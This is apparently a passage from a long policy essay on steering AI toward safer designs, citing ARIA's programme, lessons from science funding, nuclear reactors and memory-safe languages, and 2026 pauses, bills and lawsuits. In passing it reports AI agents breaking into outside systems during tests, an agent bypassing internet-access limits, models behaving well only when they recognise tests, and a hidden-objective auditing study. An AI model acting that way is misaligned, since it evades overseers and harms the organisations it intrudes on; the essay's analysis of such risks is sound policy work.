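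Rapid progress in mainstream AI led ARIA to cancel one part of the programme, which would have paid a team to adapt machine learning models to work with the new mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. One of them asked why they did not stop immediately, and they did. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the tools instead.

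ARIA then cancelled a planned round of funding for applications in areas such as industrial control and turned to cybersecurity. It had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now focuses on helping society withstand powerful AI.

The programme's results so far are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and is now developing applications with industrial partners. The main product, an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, is still under development. There is better evidence that formal verification itself can work. In an earlier DARPA programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating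 system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have taken far more effort for larger systems, and ARIA hopes AI can reduce that effort.

ARIA set out to change how people deploy powerful AI, but it now builds tools that check some of what ordinary AI produces. The new aim is useful, but a proof that a firewall works proves nothing about the agent that wrote it. Ammann acknowledges that how much help the programme can get from AI agents still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

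The toolkit may spread more easily as a result. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want it for training, because a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than an ordinary test. A program that is supposed to sort lists could pass 20 tests by storing the 20 answers, but a proof would have to show that it sorts every list. Proof checking would fit into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and it could make the models more capable as well as their software more secure.

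### What has held them back

| | Assistance games | Scientist AI | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Better than a tuned rival at helping a simulated player in Minecraft | A theorem with untested assumptions | Earlier verified software resisted attack; ARIA's tools are unfinished |
| Funding | Mostly university research | Nearly $30 million at launch, then up to CAD $300 million | £59 million from ARIA |
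| Users | Researchers | None yet; first products due in 2027 | Industrial partners in early projects |

Lack of money explains some of these cases better than others. Canada and Germany's grant to LawZero is large for safety research but only about 1 per cent of what Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI in 2022, and it came too recently to have affected the results. ARIA's programme had money but decided not to spend it as planned, because mainstream AI was moving faster than a specialised team could. Guaranteed safe AI also requires customers to define acceptable risk in advance, which suits a power grid better than a general assistant.

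The main obstacle to assistance games is that training on human feedback gave companies a cheaper approximation. Russell's design would be most valuable when a capable machine is confident and wrong, which customers rarely see when they compare chatbots. None of the three designs has a track record, so companies may ignore them even if they are no worse than current methods.

Scientist AI may get the fairest trial, since its first use is as a guardrail for AI agents rather than a replacement for them. LawZero could run the guardrail and an ordinary monitor on the same records of agents' behaviour, then compare how many harmful actions each misses, how many harmless actions each blocks and how long each takes. A good result would give companies a reason to try the guardrail but would not show that they could do without the agents.

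## How easily have scientists and engineers been redirected in other fields?

A safer design such as LawZero's can spread only if other researchers and engineers adopt it, and most of them already have a speciality, colleagues and equipment. Economists have measured how strongly such commitments keep researchers from changing direction in biomedicine, where the US government keeps detailed records of who applied for which grant. Engineers have also had to choose between an established technology and one that its supporters call safer. The established technology remains dominant in nuclear power but is being replaced in parts of the software industry.

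### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, awards many of its grants to projects that scientists propose themselves. It also sets aside money, usually $2–3 million at a time, for competitions on narrow topics such as brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data on 453 of these competitions, held between 2006 and 2009, to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual work.

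Myers first needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move. He took an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles, and compared each competition's announcement with each scientist's earlier papers. The similarity of documents $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}$$

where $w_{j,a}$ is the weight of topic $j$ in document $a$. The weight rises with the number of times the topic comes up in the document, and is proportional to $\sqrt{1/f_j}$, where $f_j$ is how common the topic is in the whole literature. Other things being equal, sharing a topic that is 100 times rarer therefore adds 100 times as much to the score.

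Myers then looked at which scientists entered each competition. If scientists skip a distant competition with a small prize but enter an equally distant one with a large prize, the difference between the prizes indicates how much money it takes to get them to move. He also accounted for larger prizes attracting more applicants, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning.

Getting a scientist to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their previous work took a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the summary of an earlier version of Myers's study, which puts this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change, as Myers's example illustrates. A researcher has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same animals,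 and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The researcher would need about four times the expected funding to be as happy with the DNA vaccine project as with the dengue one, although most outsiders would describe both as testing vaccines on monkeys.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an article for a general audience, Myers (2019) puts the price of changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent at roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. Part of that sum reflects equipment, since a single laboratory instrument often costs over $100,000. The less visible part reflects factors such as scientists' specialised knowledge and their liking for their own subjects.

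Scientists' familiarity with a topic mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect on entry of being at the 80th percentile. A funder can therefore get a new topic studied much more cheaply by finding people who are nearly working on it already than by tempting the average scientist. Myers's estimates may also be too high for topics that scientists like, because NIH staff told him that they use these competitions to fill gaps where the NIH had no active grants.

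The competitions did change what the winners worked on. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. The competitions may still be worth more than their extra cost, because Myers also found that they attracted more productive scientists.

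### When a leading scientist dies

If established researchers are hard to redirect, a field might change direction faster when new people come in. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still doing research when they died, at an average age of 61.

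The researchers used the same library algorithm to draw the boundaries of small subfields around each scientist's recent papers. One of the 452 was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. A paper from his laboratory on how yeast forms spores had 72 close relatives in the literature, and these made up one subfield. For comparison, the researchers took papers from the same journal and year by eminent scientists of similar age who had not died, such as one by Alan Perelson on the hepatitis C virus. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. In simplified form, they estimated

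$$E[y_{it}]=\exp\left(\beta_1\,\text{After}_{it}+\beta_2\,\text{After}_{it}\times\text{Treat}_i+\text{controls}\right)$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of papers in subfield $i$ in year $t$, $\text{After}$ is 1 once the star has died (or, in a comparison subfield, once the matched star has) and $\text{Treat}$ is 1 only where there was a real death. The effect of the death is $e^{\beta_2}-1$.

The number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent ($\beta_2$ = 0.082). Co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of each subfield's papers, so a subfield that would have produced 100 papers, 11 of them by co-authors, produced about 9 by co-authors and 97 by others. The total barely changed, but non-collaborators wrote a larger share of it. The new authors came mostly from outside the subfield and worked on its central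 questions, though they drew on other literature and seldom built on the star's work. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars kept outsiders away from grants and journals. Fewer than 1 per cent of the dead scientists sat on an NIH review panel, for example. The prospect of challenging a leader in the leader's own field seems to have deterred outsiders. But fewer outsiders entered where the star's surviving collaborators formed a tight group or held posts that gave them influence over money and publication.

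Nobody can use this as a policy, and it is weaker support for Max Planck's remark that new truths must wait for their opponents to die than the paper's title suggests. The subfields were tiny, and all the research took place within the settled framework of molecular biology. Azoulay and colleagues point out that earlier studies of real paradigm shifts found little evidence that older scientists accept them more slowly. Bao and colleagues showed that in machine learning after 2012, outsiders did not have to wait for anyone to die. Perhaps a method that clearly works better can overcome a leader's prestige, whereas prestige counts for more in ordinary research, where the advantage of a new idea is harder to see.

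### When a government withholds money

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if it used existing cell lines. The policy tried to steer science for an ethical reason, since making a new line destroyed an embryo. It cost the government little because it only withheld funding.

*Growing Stem Cells*, an early draft by Furman, Murray and Stern, explains that the policy provided the first federal funding the field had ever had. Scientists could also use new lines with non-federal money. ITIF's *Federal Funding for R&D* (2012), a commentary from a Washington think tank, is therefore too strong in calling the policy a ban on federal funding.

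Because the policy came as a surprise, it made a good natural experiment. Furman and colleagues compared the growth of American research on these cells with the growth expected from trends in other countries and in comparable fields that the policy did not affect. American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level.

The gap then narrowed. Furman and colleagues found that the recovery after 2003 came from researchers at elite American institutions and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. These researchers were best able to find private money or use cell lines abroad. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the policy increased funding worldwide by provoking state governments, companies and philanthropists to contribute. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. It is hard to know how much of this money would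 have come anyway. The policy delayed American work by a few years and moved some of it to richer universities and other countries, but it plainly did not stop the research. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

A substitute probably did more to reduce the field's reliance on embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells. Many laboratories adopted the technique because it was convenient and could produce cells matched to a particular patient, reasons that did not depend on any particular view of embryos.

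### Reactors that came from submarines

Nearly all American nuclear power stations, and most of those elsewhere, use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses their history to illustrate Brian Arthur's theory of lock-in. Cowan attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which wanted a compact engine for submarines, adopted light water early and developed it heavily. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955. By the time a civilian market emerged, light water had a long lead, and it was entrenched before the other designs were ready.

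The government then paid to build on that lead. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear technology, accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. On average, around 40 per cent of the agency's share went to power reactors, or roughly 4 to 8 per cent of the federal total. Congress also limited what reactor owners had to pay after an accident. By one very uncertain estimate, this protection had been worth at least as much by 2005 as the agency spent on all its civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. The stated aims were to provide cheap energy for industry and to keep ahead of other countries in atomic technology.

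The main safety problem with these reactors is that the fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops. A large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off about 200 megawatts in the first moments after shutdown. If the pumps fail and nobody restores the cooling, the fuel can melt, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Some gas-cooled designs avoid this by using small cores and heat-resistant fuel, so the heat escapes by itself before anything melts.

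*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer design even after severe accidents. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), an essay on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, goes further, claiming that light water blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. The first claim is plausible, but the second is hard to establish, because problems such as leaks, delays and cost overruns have yet to show up in a design that exists mainly on paper. Utilities that tried gas cooling had mixed results. The Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado ran from 1979 to 1989 and spent much of that time out of service. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades, at great expense, before ordering a light-water one. Canada developed a heavy-water design and kept it, which suggests that a determined government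 could resist the dominant technology.

China has gone furthest with the safer gas-cooled type. Construction of a demonstration plant at Shidao Bay began in 2012, and the plant entered commercial operation in 2023. In tests that year, engineers cut the power to its two reactors one at a time, and each cooled down without pumps or human help, which is good evidence for the safety claim. However, the two reactors together generate about 200 megawatts of electricity, a fifth of what one large light-water reactor does. Nearly 70 years after the *Nautilus*, nobody had yet shown that the safer design could compete on price.

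### A safer way to write software

Programmers have been more successful at replacing an established method with a safer one. Much of the world's basic software is written in C or C++, languages that let a program write to almost any part of the computer's memory. If a programmer reserves space for ten numbers and the program stores an eleventh, the extra number may overwrite whatever is stored next in memory. An attacker who controls that number can sometimes take over the machine. "Memory-safe" languages prevent such mistakes or stop the program when one occurs.

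Java has offered this protection since 1995, but it relies on a background process that frees unused memory, which can make programs slower and less predictable. That made it a poor choice for the core of an operating system. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, does most of the checking before the program runs and is about as fast as C++. The protection had therefore been available for 20 years before these programmers could use it without giving up speed.

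Google began to move new Android code to Java, Kotlin and Rust. *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), by Jeffrey Vander Stoep, an engineer on the Android security team, reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, according to *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), by Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert. By Google's count, the share dropped below 20 per cent in 2025. The earlier drop in the number of vulnerabilities is more convincing than the drop in their share, because a share can fall just because other kinds of flaw become more common.

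Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. Programmers find and fix flaws over time, so old code tends to be safer than new code. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line. Suppose that new code adds 40 flaws to a system each year and that programmers fix a quarter of the existing flaws each year (invented figures). The system settles at 160 flaws, where programmers fix as many each year as new code adds. If new code then stops adding flaws, the total falls by a quarter each year, to 38 after five years. Rewriting the old code would have cost far more and would have started with the code that tends to have the fewest flaws per line.

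The approach depended on the new language working alongside the old one. In 2024 Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to make Rust easier to combine with C++. Google has not published the full cost of the change, but retraining seems to have been manageable. In a Google survey, more than two-thirds of developers said they felt confident contributing to Rust code within two months. An Android programmer who learns Rust still knows how Android works, and so doesn't lose years of specialised knowledge as a biomedical scientist who changes topic can.

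Rust's practical benefits also helped its adoption. Google reported in 2025 that it had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that they spent 25 per cent less time in review. Google promotes Rust, and the programmers who chose it first may have been better than average, so these figures could overstate its benefits. But they gave managers who were not very worried about memory safety a reason to approve the switch.

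The US government came in later and relied on persuasion rather than legally binding rules. In 2022 the National Security Agency advised organisations to move to memory-safe languages where possible. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners asked software makers in 2023 to publish plans for doing so, and the White House made the same case in *Back to the Building Blocks* (2024). Later that year the cybersecurity agency and the FBI said that makers of existing products for critical infrastructure should have a plan by the start of 2026. Google had announced support for Rust in Android in 2021, so the guidance cannot have started Android's change, though it may have encouraged slower companies.

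This case meets the test for steering better than the others. Google's engineers intended the change, made it in their own product and did so mainly for security. They were also unusually well placed to make it, because they controlled the code and their employer bore the consequences of the flaws.

### How far the comparisons reach

Retraining is probably less of an obstacle in AI than in biomedicine. A machine learning researcher who changes problems keeps the same programming tools and much of the same hardware, and the penalty for not moving after 2012 was small. Myers's finding about similarity should still hold, so it should be easier to recruit researchers for a safety project that uses neural networks than for one that requires formal proofs. His other finding suggests that if a new direction is funded by a single round of grants, researchers may return to their earlier work when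 the money runs out.

Other fields' ways of evaluating safety carry over to AI only in part. Google could count memory-safety flaws every year and see the number fall. Meltdowns are too rare to show which reactor design is safer, so reactor designers had to rely on calculations and tests. AI developers can count how often a model makes things up or breaks a rule in testing, but the failures that worry Russell and Bengio most are too dangerous to wait for. A safer AI design may therefore be adopted more easily if its makers can show that it also reduces some frequent, countable failure.

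Sunk investment is also different in AI. A power station can run for 60 years, whereas companies replace their leading AI models within months, so they have many more chances to change the design. Android's gradual approach could suit AI systems made of separate programs, where a company could, for instance, add a new kind of monitor and leave the rest alone. It does not suit the inside of a neural network, because although a programmer can write one function in Rust and have the compiler check it, nobody can yet make one part of a network safe and leave the other parts for later.

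Most American academic biologists depend on one public agency. In AI, Google, Microsoft and Meta were already outspending the US government several times over in 2022, so a refusal of public money like the one in 2001 would mainly hurt universities and hardly affect the leading laboratories. The stem-cell case suggests that poorer universities would suffer most. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences that need very large and specialised equipment, as training the largest AI models does, whereas an outsider with a good idea about yeast could start with a modest laboratory.

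The slow pace of change also works against reformers. Google took about five years to cut the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory-safety flaws by two-thirds, even though it was in charge throughout. An AI programme that took as long would have to be designed for systems that do not exist yet, and ARIA has already abandoned one plan because the technology moved faster than expected.

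Secrecy may be the hardest difference between AI and these other fields to overcome. The newcomers who revived a subfield after its star scientist died could read everything the star had published. American stem-cell researchers could join foreign colleagues because each side knew what the other was doing, and anyone can inspect most of Android's code and its published list of flaws. But the leading AI companies keep many of their training methods secret. Outsiders can therefore spend years improving a safer alternative to a system that its makers have already replaced, and they may not find out until the next model goes on sale.

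## Who could steer the next shift, and by what means?

Outsiders who learn about an AI system only when it goes on sale face what David Collingridge, a British historian of science, called the "dilemma of control". In *The social control of technology* (1980), he argued that nobody can predict a new technology's social effects, and that by the time the effects are obvious, the technology is often too much a part of economic life to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become known late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people put it into products and use it on a large scale.

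Much of that knowledge about AI agents came in the summer of 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Few people could have foreseen this in 2020 from GPT-3, which could only continue a text. By 2026 the companies had built their products and data centres around GPT-3's successors.

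The dilemma doesn't fit AI perfectly. Wiener warned about badly chosen objectives in 1960, so researchers had a general idea of the danger long before they could tell which systems it would affect. Companies also get a chance to change course with each new model. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and he advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse. Someone who followed his advice would ask both how safe a new kind of AI looked and how hard it would be to abandon.

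Another response is to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended this in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea in more detail and suggests delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that make a dangerous technology safer, defend people against it or replace it. Suppose AI agents will be able to break into most hospitals' computers in three years, but software that can stop them is five years away. Hospitals would be vulnerable for two years. Delaying the agents by two years would close the gap. Finishing the software two years sooner would also close it, and would not require the agents' makers to agree.

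Another version of *Differential technology development* gives low-emission energy as a precedent. But governments that promoted wind and solar power already knew that carbon dioxide warms the climate. With AI, somebody has to judge in advance which technology will reduce risk, so the strategy still faces Collingridge's dilemma. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that such judgements are sometimes possible.

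### Slowing down in 2026

The autumn of 2026 is a good test of who controls AI, because the heads of the leading companies publicly called for change. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as their own employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

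Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and mostly concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits.

Some companies also paused work temporarily. OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It then withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

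Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller experiments continued. Pretraining is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others would follow.

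Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the training begin. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Evaluators inside the company could settle such questions. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the laboratories, partly to protect their trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

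These measures mostly slowed AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes speed from direction, saying that developers need "to not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". But by steering, Amodei mainly means training models carefully, looking inside them and holding back the ones that seem dangerous, all within the present approach. Starting a model's training in January instead of November doesn't change what kind of model it is. If a safer design needed two more years of work, a six-week delay would provide about 6 per cent of that time, and only if somebody used it to work on that design.

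### A limit with a condition

A delay can change a field's direction if companies have to do something specific to end it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed such a delay. Developers would agree not to exceed a set level of capability until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would also agree on how to challenge each new model's "safety case" by the time anyone first used the model. A safety case is the argument and evidence that a model is safe enough to use.

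Pachocki would base the limit partly on log-perplexity, the average penalty that pretraining minimises. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives the correct next word or word fragment has risen from 37 to 47 per cent. He expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 per cent.

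Pachocki lists several of the measure's weaknesses. Laboratories use different data, and writing out a chain of thought makes a model much more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who is unsure that it is the right measure but prefers it to counting computing power, because much of the acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently.

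The proposal could also backfire. A limit on text prediction alone would push companies towards training models to pursue results, because they could still add capability through reinforcement learning. Pachocki wants the limit to include "other measurements", and one of these would have to cover reinforcement learning. With that addition, his rule would probably do more to redirect AI than any of the pauses did, because a company that kept its models easy to monitor could proceed sooner.

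### Who holds the levers

| Lever | Who holds it | Mainly affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Governments and foundations | Direction | Small beside company spending |
| Benchmarks and prizes | Any organiser whom researchers trust | Direction | Dangerous failures are hard to score |
| Computing power | AI companies, chip makers, the US government | Speed | Limits how much companies build, not what kind of system |
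| Law and liability | Congress, states, courts | Speed | Political opposition; damages limited by a company's wealth |
| Agreement among laboratories | A few chief executives | Speed | Nobody can enforce it |
| Choice of employer | Researchers | Company practices | Works best on practices that outsiders can see |

A grant can fund a design before any company wants it, while changing direction is still easy. It can sustain work on an alternative, as Canada and Germany's grant does for LawZero, but it cannot stop anyone from building the dominant kind of system. A company can also hire away the researchers if their work proves useful.

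Controlling access to computing power is a more forceful way to steer research, because nobody can train a leading model without it. The US government already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push in Congress for stricter controls, following allegations that a data-centre company in Singapore helped supply restricted chips.

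Some lawmakers use computing power to decide which companies a law should cover. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill and a federal bill both set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. Suppose a model takes $3\times10^{26}$ operations to train, and better methods halve that figure every year. After two years, a company could train an equally capable model with $0.75\times10^{26}$ operations and escape the law. Chips also run safe and dangerous networks equally well, so rationing chips slows both. A government that wanted to change the direction of research could instead give free computing time for work on particular designs.

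Congress had many proposals for regulating AI by the end of 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

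Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and his administration helped defeat the Utah bill. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. None of these bills, as reported, would require companies to build a different kind of system.

Liability gives companies a reason to look for safer designs on their own, but that reason is weakest for the worst harms, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion releases a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. Amodei wants both regulation and liability because he does not think liability alone is enough.

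California is testing the courts' power by suing OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state filed the suit in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants injunctions and any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction requiring particular safeguards could change OpenAI's practice more than the fine. No court has ruled on the case yet.

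Researchers have some power because companies compete to hire them. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals, though he thinks the effects are usually good. This pressure works for a practice that a rival can copy without changing the rest of its work. A researcher who wants a different kind of system needs an employer that is building one, and few are. Amodei also acknowledges a drawback, since the method works best for a leading company and a leading company speeds up the field.

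### Could a contest reward safety?

DARPA's speech contests used a small budget to redirect a field, which makes a similar contest for AI safety attractive, though safety would probably be harder to measure. Speech recognisers made frequent errors that anyone could count, and they couldn't behave differently in a test, as newer AI systems might.

Serious failures of AI agents may be rare. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each task, and the tasks are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

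$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tasks without a failure, a judge can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. An agent that does a million tasks a day could still fail at 3,000 of them. Models may also recognise tests, and Pachocki expects them to get better at it. If a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, the measured failure rate will be a tenth of the true one.

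Organisers can avoid part of this problem by planting the failures themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model with a concealed aim to exploit errors in the reward models that companies use for human feedback. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A funder could repeat this every year with new models and score the teams on flaws found and false alarms. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, and the contest would reward teams for finding flaws rather than for designing safer models.

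In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a contest for a new encryption standard, although nobody could directly measure how safe a design was. It received 15 eligible designs, and the entrants and other experts spent the next few years trying to break them. The agency announced its choice in 2000. The winners received no cash prize, but their design became the government's standard and then much of the world's. An AI contest could require every system to do the same useful work and invite rival teams to try to make it misbehave. The government could then buy the system that held up best.

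An encryption method, however, fits in a short document that anyone can study, whereas the leading AI companies keep their methods secret and a competitive model is very expensive to train. A contest is therefore more realistic for components, such as monitors, than for whole systems, though it could still influence what researchers count as progress. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, who suggests judging AI the way people judge airlines, by punctuality and the time since the last crash.

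### What might come next

The best-known candidates to succeed today's language models did not begin as safety proposals. Yann LeCun wants to replace text prediction with "world models", networks that learn how the world changes, largely from observation. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes that these networks predict an abstract summary of the next situation and ignore irrelevant detail. A model trained on footage of a road would predict that a car will turn, but not how every leaf will move.

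The system then uses the world model to plan. If $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ an action, $f$ the world model and $C$ a cost, it looks for the actions that give

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}C(s_t)\qquad\text{where } s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

This design uses goal-directed optimisation. LeCun would build safety into the cost function, which engineers could change without retraining the world model. They could also check a plan's predicted result before allowing the system to act. But the design brings back the delivery company's problem, because the planner could exploit whatever the cost function leaves out. People may also find the abstract summaries harder to read than a chain of thought. A world model without the planner would be a safer product, and would resemble Scientist AI in some ways.

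In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton instead propose agents that keep learning from the results of their actions, perhaps for years. They suggest basing rewards on measurements, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and using the user's feedback to determine how the agent combines them. They argue that an agent could notice that people are unhappy and correct its reward, and that the time needed for physical experiments limits how fast it can improve. They also admit that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts on its own for long periods.

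Continual learning would also weaken most of the safeguards that lawmakers and companies discussed in 2026. Audits, safety cases and release decisions all depend on testing a finished model. If an agent keeps changing after its release, a test in January may be a poor guide to how it will behave in March.

The next shift may also be further progress in pretraining, which Pachocki expects to bring new, unplanned abilities. He also expects the main current methods of checking models' alignment to become less reliable at the same time. LeCun's and Silver and Sutton's proposals would both make the pursuit of results more central than it was in GPT-3. A change of method is therefore no reason to expect a change of objective framework, and people who want a different framework will have to work to bring it about.

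### The case against steering

One objection is that whoever steers may pick the wrong design, as American governments arguably did with light-water reactors. The usual reply is to support several designs at once. If each of four designs independently had a 20 per cent chance of working, the probability that at least one worked would be $1-0.8^4$, or about 59 per cent. But the designs might all fail for the same reason, for instance because nobody can specify harm well enough, and then four would be little better than one. Funders would also have to drop the failures. Even so, supporting several designs is better than choosing one now, when none has a track record.

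A second objection is that careful developers will lose to careless ones. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that switched to a design two years behind would therefore trail nearly all its competitors.

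*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slower development, and that the United States therefore needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious about a deal, and resume as slowly as competition allowed if negotiations failed. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which falls far short of such an agreement.

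The objection is much stronger against slowing AI research than against redirecting it. LawZero can develop an alternative while every company continues at full speed, and a company would lose its lead only by adopting that alternative before it is competitive. To prevent that, LawZero would have to improve the alternative, or governments would have to require its safety properties of every company.

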